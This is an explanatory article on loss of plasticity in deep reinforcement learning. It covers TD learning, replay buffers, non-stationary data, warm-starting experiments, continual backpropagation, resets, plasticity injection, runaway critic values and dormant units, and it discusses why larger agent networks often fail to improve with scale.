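# Loss of plasticity in deep reinforcement learning, and why larger networks often fail to improve with scale

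## How does a deep reinforcement learning agent learn?

Deep reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an artificial neural network learns to make decisions by trial and error. A program called the agent acts in an environment, such as a video game or a simulated robot, receives a numerical reward for what it does, and adjusts its network so that later actions earn more. Such agents have beaten the best human players of Go and Dota 2, and engineers use the same methods to control robots. A recurring problem is that a network can gradually become worse at learning from new data, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Another is that a larger network often performs no better than a small one. Understanding either problem requires knowing that the agent produces its own training data while it learns.

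### Rewards, values and the TD target

At each step, the environment is in a state s, such as the positions and speeds of a robot's joints or the last few frames of a game. The agent picks an action a, and the environment returns a reward r and moves to a next state s′. The agent's rule for picking actions is called its policy, and each record (s, a, r, s′) is called a transition.

The agent's aim is a high return, meaning the sum of all rewards to come, with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less:

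return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away is weighted by about 37%, and an agent that earned a reward of 1 at every step forever would have a return of 100. The value function Q(s, a) is the expected return when the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. If the agent had the best achievable Q for every action, it could act optimally by taking the action with the highest value.

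It does not know Q, so it trains a network to predict it. Waiting for the end of each game and adding up the rewards would be slow. Most agents instead use the fact that the value of an action equals the reward it brings plus the discounted value of the situation it leads to. A single transition is then enough to form a temporal-difference (TD) target:

y = r + γ Q(s′, a′)

Here a′ is the action the policy would choose in the next state. The loss is the squared error between target and prediction, (y − Q(s, a))². For each update, the agent takes a small batch of transitions, computes how the loss would change with each weight in the network (the gradient), and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets the size of the step. Using one of the network's own predictions in the target y is called bootstrapping.

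*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced the deep Q-network (DQN), which predicts Q for every available action from the pixels of a game screen and uses the highest predicted value in s′ to form the target. This works because a joystick and a button allow few actions, between 4 and 18 in the games tested. A motor can apply any force within a range, so a network cannot have a separate output for each possible force.

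Agents that take such continuous actions usually have two networks. The critic predicts future reward and learns from TD targets as above, while the actor chooses the actions. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) developed Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) for this setting in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*. SAC trains the actor to earn a high return while acting as randomly as it can. The actor's loss is α log π(a|s) − Q(s, a), where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a, Q(s, a) is the critic's prediction, and α sets the weight given to randomness. Because this loss contains no reward from the environment, the actor learns about reward only through the critic's predictions, and a critic that has stopped learning will mislead it.

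### Old experience and fresh experience

DQN and SAC are off-policy methods, so they can learn from transitions that an earlier version of the policy collected. They store these transitions in a large replay buffer and draw a random batch from it for each update. Mnih and colleagues trained for ten million frames and kept the latest million in the buffer. They used a buffer because it lets the agent learn from each transition many times, random draws break up the strong similarity between successive frames, and mixing experience from many past policies smooths out abrupt changes in the data.

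On-policy methods need data from the current policy or one very close to it. The best known is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), described in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017). PPO collects a batch of experience, makes several passes of updates over it, then discards it and collects another. The updates use a clipped objective that discourages large changes to the policy. PPO also has a critic, which predicts the value V(s) of a state without reference to a particular action and is again trained with a squared-error loss. Haarnoja and colleagues regard the need to keep collecting new samples as a main reason why on-policy learning is inefficient.

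How much an off-policy agent reuses its stored data depends on the replay ratio, the number of gradient updates per environment step. The survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Klein, Luther and colleagues, 2024) gives a ratio of 0.25 for the original DQN, or one update every four steps, and 1 for SAC. With batches of 32 transitions, a ratio of 0.25 means that the agent trains on each transition about eight times, on average, before the transition leaves the buffer. In many algorithms, raising the ratio makes performance worse, even though it is meant to help the agent learn more from the same experience.

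Bootstrapping can also make training unstable. An update that raises the prediction for s will often raise the prediction for s′ too, because the two states look alike, and this raises the target. Agents therefore compute the target with a target network, a separate copy of the network that changes more slowly. Some versions of DQN copy the weights to the target network at intervals. SAC uses a moving average, so after each update, every weight in the target network moves a small fraction of the way towards the corresponding weight in the critic.

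### Why the training data never settle

A reinforcement learning agent learns from non-stationary data, meaning that the inputs or their targets change over time. In photo recognition, by contrast, the pictures and their labels stay the same throughout training.

An agent's training data changes with its policy. Mnih and colleagues give the example of an agent whose best action is currently to move left, so most of its training samples come from the left-hand side of the screen. If an update makes moving right look better, most samples will then come from the right-hand side. The data also shifts over longer stretches of training, as an agent that learns to survive the opening of a game reaches later scenes that its early data did not contain. The replay buffer makes these changes more gradual but does not prevent them.

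Bootstrapping changes the targets, and this can happen when the inputs stay exactly as they were. Take a transition with a reward of 1, a discount of 0.99 and a predicted value of 10 for the next state. The target is

1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9

Suppose that training brings the prediction for this transition to 10.9, so that its error is zero. Other transitions then show that the next state is better than the network had predicted, and its value rises to 12. The same transition, with the same reward, now has the target

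1 + 0.99 × 12 = 12.88

A prediction that was exactly right is now 1.98 too low, with a squared error of 3.92, although nothing in the environment has changed. A target network delays the change in the target but doesn't prevent it. Targets move this way even for an agent that learns only from a fixed file of recorded experience.

In ordinary training, the two kinds of change cause each other. Better predictions improve the policy, which leads to new states and higher rewards, and these change the predictions again. Some environments add to the effect. Klein and colleagues note that the Atari game Seaquest gives larger rewards as play goes on. They consider non-stationarity the most likely cause of loss of plasticity, though researchers still disagree about how it causes it.

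### Inside the network

A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. The most common function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so 3 stays 3 and −3 becomes 0. When a ReLU outputs zero, the gradient through it is also zero, so training does not correct a unit that outputs zero for every input.

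The layers between input and output are hidden layers. The outputs of the last one are the network's features, and the final prediction is just a weighted sum of them:

Q(s, a) = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

where the φs are the features and the ws the weights of the output layer. If two states have identical features, they get identical predictions, whatever the output weights may be. All the work of telling good situations from bad ones has to happen in the earlier layers.

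Width is the number of units in a layer, and depth is the number of layers. A network's size is usually measured by its parameter count, the total number of weights and biases. Doubling the width of two successive hidden layers quadruples the number of weights between them. Two layers of 512 units have 512 × 512 = 262,144 weights between them, while two layers of 1,024 units have 1,048,576. Adding another layer of 512 units to the narrower network adds only 262,144 weights.

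The networks in this research are small by the standards of other fields. The first DQN had two convolutional layers, which apply the same small grids of weights across the whole image, and one hidden layer of 256 units, with about 680,000 parameters in total. Schulman and colleagues used a policy network with two hidden layers of 64 units each to control simulated robots. The agent in *V-Simba* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which learns control from images, has 5 million parameters.

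That agent also uses some standard techniques to keep the numbers inside a network stable. Layer normalisation rescales the values in a layer, separately for each input, so that they have a mean of zero and a fixed spread. A residual connection adds the input of a group of layers to its output, which gives signals and gradients a direct path around the group. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each update, and Kim and colleagues use a penalty on squared weights for the same purpose.

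### Benchmarks and scores

Most of the evidence on plasticity and scale comes from two families of tasks. The first is a collection of more than fifty games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s console. An agent usually plays them from the screen image. A full training run lasts 200 million frames per game, or about 39 days of continuous play. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (Kaiser, Babaeizadeh et al., 2019) set a far smaller budget of 100,000 agent steps, which is about two hours of play because each step covers four frames. The resulting benchmark, Atari-100k, has 26 games. Researchers often train on it with high replay ratios because data are so scarce.

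Raw points mean different things in different games, so researchers convert them:

normalised score = (agent − random play) / (human − random play)

An agent that acts at random gets 0 and an average human player gets 1.

The other family is the DeepMind Control Suite (DMC), introduced by Tassa, Doron and colleagues in *DeepMind Control Suite* (2018), in which an agent must balance, steer or walk a simulated body. Each action consists of continuous values, one for a cart with a pole on it and 21 for a simplified humanoid. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 at each step and an episode lasts 1,000 steps, so every task is scored from 0 to 1,000. According to *dm_control* (2020), a later description of the suite, 1,000 is usually out of reach, but a score below 800 is certainly less than the best possible. The tasks vary widely in difficulty, and *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement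 Learning* (2025), which uses 27 of them, classes all those with humanoid and dog bodies as hard.

A benchmark result is an average over many tasks and a few training runs, and the choice of average matters. Suppose eight runs have normalised scores of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 and 50. The mean is 6.6, which is far from every score. An outlier that large is realistic, since some agents score above 50 on the game James Bond. Outliers barely affect the median, but nearly half of the scores could fall to zero without changing it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) recommends the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the scores and averages the rest. In this example it is 0.5.

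"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" showed how much luck affects published comparisons. The study trained five well-known algorithms 100 times each on Atari-100k, then drew small samples from those runs to see what a typical paper might have reported. Median scores remained uncertain even with 50 runs, and most papers had used three or five. On the DeepMind Control suite (DMC), most of the algorithms examined did not consistently rank above the ones they were supposed to improve on. Many papers now give confidence intervals, but a small gap between two methods with five runs each is still weak evidence that one is better.

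### What size does elsewhere

In supervised learning, where a network trains on fixed examples with fixed answers, the effect of size is much easier to predict. The same holds for language models that learn to predict the next word of stored text. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the loss of such models falls along a smooth curve as the model, the dataset or the computing budget grows, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. The curve is a power law:

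L(C) = L∞ + A·C^(−α)

Here C is the model size, the amount of data or the amount of computation, L∞ is a floor that the loss approaches, and A and α are constants fitted to experiments. The exponent α is often small, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, so the loss falls slowly as C grows. If α were 0.05, ten times the computation would remove only about 11% of the loss above the floor. The exponent can also change with how the data are prepared, according to *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), so researchers have to measure the curve again in each setting. Within a setting, though, they can often predict the loss of a much larger model from a few small ones.

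Reinforcement learning has had no comparable rule. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), which tries to fit scaling curves for agents, points out that the supervised curves may not carry over because an agent's experience keeps changing as its policy changes. For most of the field's history, someone who doubled the width of an agent's network could not predict how the score would change, and it often went down.

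## What is loss of plasticity, and how do we know agents suffer it?

Plasticity is a network's ability to learn from new data or new targets within a given training budget. An agent's score can stop rising without any loss of plasticity, because the agent already plays as well as the game allows or has never tried the actions that would earn more. To show that a network has become worse at learning, researchers therefore compare it with a fresh network that gets the same task and the same amount of training.

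### The definition

Several groups had defined loss of plasticity in slightly different ways before Klein and colleagues combined their versions into one. In this definition, a network trains on a series of tasks, numbered 1 to T. A task is a collection of inputs and targets together with a loss function, so a change in an agent's policy or in its TD targets can count as a new task. On the last task, a network with weights θ has the average loss

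c(θ) = E[L(g(x; θ), y)]

Here g(x; θ) is the network's prediction for the input x, y is the target, L is the loss function, and E stands for the average over the task's data. Let O(θ) be the weights that result from training on the last task, starting from θ and using a fixed budget of updates. The loss of plasticity is then

C = c(O(θ)) − c(O(θ₀))

where θ are the weights that the network brings from the earlier tasks and θ₀ are fresh random weights. The full definition also allows for an intervention, such as a reset, that changes the old weights before training on each task begins.

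Suppose both networks get 1,000 updates. The fresh one reaches a loss of 0.20 and the old one reaches 0.35, so the loss of plasticity is 0.15. If the old network had reached 0.12, the result would be −0.08, meaning that its earlier training had helped. The calculation does not use either network's starting loss.

The result depends on the number of updates. After 10,000 updates, the same two networks might reach losses of 0.10 and 0.11, a difference of 0.01. That would mean the old network can still learn, but slowly. An agent rarely has that long, because its data and targets will have changed again before it catches up. The result is also measured in units of loss, so a value of 0.15 may be serious on one task and trivial on another.

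Loss of plasticity differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses its skill at an old task while learning a new one. An agent that learns the Atari game Alien, then learns Breakout as quickly as a fresh agent would, but afterwards plays Alien badly has forgotten Alien without losing plasticity. Another agent might lose plasticity without forgetting, so that it still plays Alien perfectly but can't learn Breakout. For this reason, Klein and colleagues count only performance on the final task. Many measures in continual learning, the study of networks that learn one task after another, instead average performance over all the tasks so far.

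A network can also do badly on a new task in two ways. It may fail to fit its training examples, or it may fit them but fail to generalise, giving poor answers on examples it has not seen. The definition covers both failures, because the loss can be averaged over either set of examples. Researchers have found both, but in different experiments, and evidence for one does not establish the other.

### Early training that harms generalisation

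One of the first clear demonstrations did not involve reinforcement learning. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) randomly split a set of labelled images in half. They trained a network on one half until it stopped improving, then continued training it on the whole set, a procedure called warm-starting. For comparison, they trained a second network on the whole set, starting from random weights.

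Both networks fitted the training images as well as possible, but the warm-started one did worse on new images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a standard 18-layer network reached 74.4% accuracy after a warm start and 78.0% from fresh weights. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it reached 35.0% and 41.4%. The same network lost almost nothing on SVHN, an easier set of images (93.5% against 93.6%). Logistic regression, a model with no hidden layers, lost little on any of the three sets.

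The two halves were random samples of the same pictures, so only the amount of data changed between the stages of training, not the kind. A few passes over the first half were enough to cause harm. Ash and Adams tried every combination of four batch sizes and three learning rates to close the gap. Some warm-started networks did match the fresh ones, but they took about as long to train and their final weights bore little relation to their starting weights, so they had in effect started over.

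A simple change to the weights worked better. Before training on the larger set, Ash and Adams multiplied every weight by a number λ between 0 and 1 and added a little random noise, a method they called shrink and perturb:

new weight = λ × old weight + noise

With λ = 0.5, a weight of 0.8 becomes 0.4 plus the noise. In a ReLU network without biases, shrinking all the weights leaves the order of the outputs unchanged, so the network still predicts the same class for every picture. It can therefore keep much of what it learned, and it still trains faster than a network that starts from scratch. In a warm-started network, new pictures produced much larger gradients than pictures it had already seen. The method also corrected this imbalance, which may explain part of the problem.

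The data in this experiment change only once, whereas an agent's data change throughout training. Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020), in *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, came closer to an agent's situation. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 for 2,500 passes and altered the data only during the first 1,000. In one version, the network began with a small part of the pictures and received more after each pass, much as an agent reaches new states when its policy improves. In another, the researchers imitated the errors of an untrained critic by starting with every label wrong and gradually correcting them. In a third, they drew new wrong labels on every pass.

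Accuracy on the training pictures ended up almost the same in every case, but accuracy on new pictures was clearly lower when the early data had been altered, even after 1,500 passes over the correct data.

To find out why, Igl and colleagues trained networks on partly altered data for 700 passes, then on the correct data for another 800. After the first stage, they measured how useful each network's features were by training a new output layer on them. Networks whose features supported only about 30% accuracy recovered well, while those whose features supported about 60% ended up markedly worse. The researchers concluded that a network keeps old features that are good enough to use, even when better ones are possible, and replaces them only if they are nearly useless. Units stuck at zero were probably not the main cause, since networks recovered well after training on the worst early data.

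For agents, Igl and colleagues proposed Iterated Relearning (ITER), which periodically trains a freshly initialised network to imitate the current agent and then replaces the agent with it. They tested ITER with PPO on ProcGen, a set of games that generates separate levels for training and testing. On the game Climber, ITER improved scores on new levels but not on the training levels, the same pattern as in the picture experiments. On BigFish it improved both. This is weaker evidence than the picture experiments, because earlier research had found that this kind of imitation can improve a network's test accuracy even when its training data never changes.

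### One task after another

A network can also become worse at learning from its current data. In *Continual Backprop*, Dohare, Sutton and Mahmood (2021) looked for this over thousands of changes in the data, whereas most earlier work had used fewer than ten.

Their smallest problem has 20-bit inputs. Five of the bits are random at every step, and the other 15 stay fixed for 10,000 steps at a time, after which one of them flips. Between flips, only 32 different inputs can occur, and the network receives each one about 300 times. A fixed network with 100 hidden units generates the targets. The learning network has five hidden units, too few to reproduce all the targets at once, so it must adapt after every flip.

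Dohare and colleagues tried six activation functions and a range of learning rates. The network's error was low early on and then rose, although with the smallest learning rate the rise could take several million examples to appear. The ReLU network ended up worse than a linear predictor, which has no hidden units.

They found the same decline in a larger network that learned to recognise handwritten digits. After each pass through 60,000 images, they rearranged the pixels of every image in the same new random order. Nothing in the network's design depended on which pixels were neighbours, so each rearrangement should be as hard for a fresh network as the one before. A steady fall in accuracy must therefore come from the network and not from harder tasks. They measured accuracy on each image before the network had trained on it in its current arrangement, so the results do not distinguish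 a declining ability to fit the training data from a declining ability to generalise to new images.

A later article by Dohare, Sutton, Mahmood and others (*Nature*, 2024) used photographs in a test called Continual ImageNet. Klein and colleagues describe it as a sequence of tasks in which a network must tell apart two of ImageNet's thousand classes.

Dohare and colleagues suspected that ordinary training loses something that the initial random weights provide, such as small weights and a variety of features. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps adding random units during training. Each step works as follows:

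1. Update all the weights by gradient descent in the usual way.
2. Add one to the age of every hidden unit and update its utility, a score of how useful it is.
3. Among the units above a minimum age, for example 100 updates, select a very small fraction with the lowest utility.
4. Give each selected unit new random incoming weights, set its outgoing weights to zero, and return its age and utility to zero.

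The utility is a running average of

|h − h̄| × (total size of outgoing weights) / (total size of incoming weights)

where h is the unit's current output and h̄ its average output. A unit whose output never changes scores zero, since a bias could do the same job. Suppose that a unit's output is 0.5 away from its average, its outgoing weights have a total size of 2 and its incoming weights a total size of 4. Its score is 0.5 × 2 / 4 = 0.25. Large incoming weights lower the score because Adam, a widely used form of gradient descent, limits how far a weight can move in one update, so a large weight takes longer to change by the same proportion.

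The algorithm sets a new unit's outgoing weights to zero so that the unit does not disturb the network's predictions. This also gives the unit a utility of zero, so without the minimum age the algorithm would immediately remove it. Replacement is slow. At a rate of one in 10,000 per update, a layer of 2,000 units gets a new unit about once every five updates.

In the reinforcement learning test, a simulated four-legged "ant" had to walk while the friction of the ground changed every ten million steps, ranging from 0.0001 to 10,000 against a standard value of 1.5. Ordinary PPO did well at first and then got much worse. Adding a penalty on large weights helped a great deal. Continual backpropagation helped most, and its agent performed as well late in training as it had at the beginning, so it is unlikely that the later ground was too difficult. But because the agents chose their own actions,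 we cannot fully tell whether the network stopped learning or the agent stopped finding good ways to walk. PPO is an on-policy method, and Juliani and Ash (2024) note in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the problem has been studied less in on-policy than in off-policy learning.

### Returning to the same game

In *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested Rainbow, an off-policy agent that adds several improvements to DQN. The agent played five Atari games in a fixed order, with 20 million frames on each, then repeated the cycle. It kept its weights and replay buffer throughout. Some of these experiments lasted 50 days.

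Rainbow usually did well on its first visit to a game. On later visits it learned more slowly and reached lower scores, and in some games it eventually stopped improving. An agent that only forgot would have to relearn each game, but it would reach its first score again every time. For comparison, Abbas and colleagues repeated the curve from Rainbow's first visit instead of running an agent that they reset at each switch. A reset agent's results would vary from visit to visit but match that curve on average, and Rainbow fell below it.

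On its tenth visit to Alien, the agent that switched between games changed its weights only 20% as much as on its first. For an agent that had played only Alien for the same number of frames, the figure was 75%. The switching agent's loss had meanwhile grown, so its network had plenty of errors to correct but was hardly correcting them. Poor exploration does not easily explain this, because it would limit the data rather than the network's response to them. Fewer than 1% of the units in the affected layers still gave a nonzero output. It is unclear how far these inactive units explain the loss of plasticity, since they could be a symptom of something else.

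Abbas and colleagues then replaced the ReLU with the concatenated ReLU, or CReLU, which gives two outputs for each input:

CReLU(x) = [ReLU(x), ReLU(−x)]

CReLU turns an input of 3 into (3, 0) and an input of −3 into (0, 3). Unless the input is exactly zero, one of the two outputs is always active and can pass on a gradient. With CReLU, the agent matched or exceeded its earlier performance each time it returned to a game.

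CReLU doubles the number of outputs, which can make the next layer larger, but a version with about half as many parameters as the original network also kept its ability to learn. When agents trained on a single game from scratch, CReLU and ReLU performed about equally well, so CReLU's advantage appeared only when the games kept changing.

The CReLU agent still forgot each game between visits and had to learn it again. In most games, it fell further and further behind an agent that had played only that game. Its plasticity was largely intact, which shows that forgetting can occur in practice without much loss of plasticity.

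Some changes of task caused no loss. When Abbas and colleagues switched between modes of a single game, Rainbow clearly deteriorated in Breakout. But in Freeway it recovered faster on later visits and beat its earlier scores, and in Space Invaders it maintained its performance in all but one mode. They ran each sequence only five times and presented the results as evidence only that such failures can happen.

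### Resets and the primacy bias

Most agents play only one game, and the data they train on change only because the agents learn. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) argued that these agents train too much on their earliest experience and then have trouble learning from what comes later.

A replay buffer makes this more likely. Suppose an agent draws 256 transitions at random after every step and never discards any. By step one million, it will have trained on a transition from step 1,000 about 1,770 times, on average, and on one from step 500,000 about 177 times. The early transitions come from a policy barely better than random. A higher replay ratio multiplies both counts.

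The remedy in that work was to reset the last layers of the network, or all of it, at fixed intervals while keeping the buffer. The new weights then learn from everything the agent has collected so far. For SAC, *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (Bordne and Biedenkapp, 2026) describes replacing the weights of both actor and critic every 200,000 steps, along with the gradient averages that Adam stores. Performance drops after each reset while the network relearns. If performance then rises above its previous level, the experience in the buffer was good enough to support the improvement, and something about the old weights was limiting the agent.

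However, a reset could raise the agent's score in either of two ways even if the old network had not lost plasticity. It changes the agent's predictions all at once, so the agent acts differently for a while and may discover states it would otherwise have missed. It also erases predictions that have grown far too large.

### Adding fresh weights without changing behaviour

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection*, Nikishin, Oh and colleagues (2023) designed a test that avoids the sudden change in behaviour. They first showed the problem in a setting with no exploration. They trained an agent on the Atari game Up'n Down for 200 million frames and saved its policy every 10 million. For each policy, they collected game states and computed the returns that followed. A separate network then had to learn to predict these returns, one policy at a time, with 1,000 training iterations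 for each.

The network fitted every task when it started each one with fresh weights, but when it kept its weights, it took longer and longer to reduce its training error, even though the tasks were closely related. This is very close to the comparison in Klein and colleagues' definition. The data were the same in both cases, and the targets were returns that the agent had actually received, so bootstrapping couldn't have caused the slowdown. The experiment shows that the changes in an agent's data are enough to cause a loss of plasticity, but it doesn't measure how much that loss lowers an agent's score when it plays.

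To measure that, Nikishin and colleagues devised plasticity injection. At some point in training, they freeze the last layers of the network, which they call the head. They then create a new head with random weights and make two identical copies of it. One copy learns and the other stays frozen. The prediction becomes

old head (frozen) + new head (learning) − copy of new head (frozen)

Suppose the old head predicts 10 for some state and each new copy predicts 0.3. The total prediction is still 10 + 0.3 − 0.3 = 10. If training later moves the learning copy to 2.3, the prediction becomes 12. The new head only has to learn a correction to the old predictions, and the number of weights in training is the same as before. The earlier layers stay in place and continue to learn.

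To diagnose an agent that has stopped improving, the researchers inject new weights into a saved copy and compare its progress with that of the same agent without them. Both versions make identical predictions at the moment of injection, so they choose actions in the same way. If the agent is stuck because it never finds the useful actions, the new weights have no better experience to learn from and the score should stay the same. If the score rises, the useful experience was within reach and the old head had failed to learn from it.

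Nikishin and colleagues applied this test to Double DQN, a more stable version of DQN, on 57 Atari games:

| Game | Without injection | With injection |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | Score stops rising | Final score doubles |
| Space Invaders | Score rises more and more slowly | Faster progress late in training |
| Assault | Score stops rising | No difference |
| Robotank | Score keeps rising | No difference |

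Assault shows how the test can rule out lost plasticity. At a score of about 2,800, the game enters a new phase that requires a previously useless action. The agent had not discovered this, and injecting fresh weights did not help it do so. The timing of an injection can also help show when plasticity loss begins to matter. In Phoenix, the results suggest that plasticity was already gone after about 25 million frames, while in Space Invaders the loss may not have mattered until about 100 million.

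The benefit across all games increased with learning rate and replay ratio, and decreased with network size. This suggests that larger networks keep their plasticity for longer, which makes it more puzzling that they so often don't score higher.

Even a positive result doesn't prove that the agent had lost plasticity. The two agents behave identically at first but diverge once the new head starts learning, and the better one may then improve further because it explores better. The old head also still contributes to the predictions, so the network has more weights in total, though no more of them are being trained. Nikishin and colleagues called lost plasticity the most likely explanation but did not claim to have proved it. For each game, they estimated the benefit using the best of three injection times, with three runs for each time, and picking the best of several noisy results tends to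 exaggerate a gain.

A negative result can also mislead. If the problem is in the earlier layers, a new head may not be enough to fix it. Injection also preserves the network's predictions, including any that have diverged.

Researchers often test on games where loss of plasticity is known to be severe. Klein and colleagues name Phoenix, Space Invaders, Seaquest, Demon Attack and Asterix as common choices. Results on these games are useful for comparing remedies, but they are weak evidence of how common the problem is across tasks.

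### Noise and runaway predictions

Bootstrapping can also cause a separate problem, called TD instability, in which a critic's predictions and targets drive each other upwards. Bordne and Biedenkapp cite 2024 work in which Hussing and colleagues attribute the primacy bias to these runaway values early in training, rather than to overfitting on early data. Resets would help under either explanation.

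Bordne and Biedenkapp tried to tell the two apart. They trained SAC on three tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite and added random noise to the agent's observations or actions. They reasoned that random errors should average out over a long run, unless the network gives too much weight to the samples it saw first. If it does, methods that preserve plasticity should help more as the noise increases. They compared ordinary SAC with versions that used resets, layer normalisation or both.

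They also measured the critic's plasticity directly during training. For a set of inputs, they took the critic's current predictions, added a random offset between −1 and 1 to each, and trained the network on these new targets for a fixed number of steps. Plasticity is the share of the loss that this removes:

plasticity = (loss before − loss after) / loss before

With offsets drawn as in this test, the loss starts at about 0.5. If it falls to 0.1, plasticity is 0.8. Because the offsets are random, the test measures how well the critic can fit new targets, not how well it generalises. The comparison is between different agents or points in training, and the formula does not include a fresh network.

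Averaged over the three tasks, the advantage of resets over ordinary SAC grew as observations became noisier. Resets alone also did better than resets with layer normalisation at every level of observation noise. With noisy actions, resets still helped, but their advantage did not grow with the noise.

The relationship between plasticity and score varied greatly by task. On quadruped-run, in which a four-legged body must run, most of the agents that never did better than random play had lost nearly all of their plasticity, and more noise led to more such agents. On humanoid-walk, many agents failed although their plasticity had fallen only slightly, so something else must make that task hard. On the easiest task, walker-run, noise left the critics more plastic on average, and the more plastic agents scored slightly lower. The researchers suggest that the noise stopped these agents from settling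 too early on simple behaviour.

Bordne and Biedenkapp looked for TD instability by recording the largest value the critic predicted in each training batch, using a replay ratio of 4. On quadruped-run with the strongest observation noise, ordinary SAC's predicted values grew dramatically and the agent never recovered. The predicted values did not grow dramatically on humanoid-walk under the same noise. In both tasks, plasticity fell most sharply at the beginning of training.

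They concluded that for SAC in noisy environments, keeping the critic's values stable matters more than preventing overfitting to early data. Runaway values ruined a run, while a gradual loss of plasticity usually only reduced performance. The evidence comes from three tasks with five runs per setting, and most of it is correlational. Runaway values can themselves destroy plasticity, so a critic that shows both could have failed for either reason. Resets fix both problems, so their success on quadruped-run doesn't show how much of the failure was due to lost plasticity.

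## Do dormant units explain the loss of plasticity?

When Rainbow stopped relearning its Atari games, fewer than 1% of the units in the affected layers still gave a nonzero output. Perhaps the network could no longer learn because most of its units had stopped working. *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to measure this inactivity. It showed that inactive units build up as an agent trains, and that replacing them often raises the agent's score. Researchers later found networks that lose plasticity while their units remain active, so inactive units are at best part of the explanation.

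### The dormancy score

Sokar and colleagues give each unit a score that compares its activity with the rest of its layer:

score = (unit's mean absolute activation) / (average of these means over the layer)

The activation is the unit's output, and the mean is over a batch of inputs, such as 64 transitions from the replay buffer. A unit is dormant if its score is at or below a threshold τ.

Suppose a layer has four units with mean activations of 4, 3, 0.98 and 0.02. Dividing each by the layer's average of 2 gives scores of 2, 1.5, 0.49 and 0.01. With τ = 0.025, only the fourth unit is dormant. With τ = 0, no unit is dormant, because a score of zero requires an output of zero for every input in the batch.

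The score can be misleading because it is relative. If all four activations fell to a hundredth of their size, the scores would stay the same. A unit can also become dormant because other units change. If the first unit's activation rose from 4 to 100, the average would rise to 26 and the third unit's score would drop from 0.49 to 0.04, with its activation still at 0.98.

### Dead, saturated and linearised units

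A unit learns through the gradient of the loss with respect to each of its incoming weights, which is a product of three numbers:

gradient = (effect of the unit's output on the loss) × (slope of the activation function) × (input to that weight)

The gradient for a weight into a ReLU unit is the product of the gradient with respect to the unit's output, the ReLU's slope, and the input to that weight. The slope is 1 when the unit's weighted sum is positive and 0 when it is negative. If the output gradient is 0.5 and the input is 2, the weight's gradient is 0.5 × 1 × 2 = 1 when the unit is active and 0.5 × 0 × 2 = 0 when it is inactive. A dead ReLU has a negative sum for every input, so the gradient for its weights is always zero. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* that these weights stay frozen unless the unit's inputs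 happen to shift in a direction that makes the sum positive again.

Units can fail in other ways too:

| Type | Typical case | Activation | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead | ReLU with a negative sum for every input | Zero | Zero |
| Dormant | Any unit far less active than its layer's average | Low or zero | May be zero, small or large |
| Saturated | Tanh unit with a very large sum for every input | High | Close to zero |
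| Linearised | ReLU with a positive sum for every input | Often high | Passes through normally |

The tanh activation function maps any sum to a value between −1 and 1. When the sum rises from 5 to 6, the output increases by less than 0.0001, so the unit barely responds to its inputs or to training. The dormancy score would miss this unit because its output is close to 1. A linearised unit can still learn, but it no longer provides the nonlinearity that lets a network represent more than a weighted sum. The terms overlap, and Klein and colleagues count dead and linearised ReLUs as kinds of saturated unit.

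### How dormancy grows in DQN

Sokar and colleagues first measured the percentage of dormant units in DQN on Atari, with τ = 0, and found that it rose steadily throughout training. They found the same trend in SAC and in DrQ(ε), a variant of DQN that trains on randomly altered copies of its game images.

The researchers suspected that changing targets caused units to go dormant, and tested this on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. When the labels stayed fixed, the percentage of dormant units fell during training. When they shuffled the labels every 20 passes through the data, the percentage rose, jumping sharply at each shuffle.

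An agent's inputs and targets both change during training. To separate their effects, Sokar and colleagues trained agents on a fixed dataset of recorded experience. The inputs no longer depended on the policy, but the TD targets still moved, and dormant units still accumulated. When fixed random targets replaced the TD targets, dormancy decreased. Changing targets are therefore enough to produce dormant units. The experiment didn't test whether changing inputs alone would also produce them.

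Higher replay ratios produced more dormant units, and the agents' scores fell at the same time. This could mean that dormancy lowers scores, or that too many updates cause both problems.

Units that became dormant usually stayed dormant. When Sokar and colleagues removed them during training, the agent did just as well with the smaller network, so these units were contributing almost nothing. The test did not measure how well the agent would have done if the units had stayed active.

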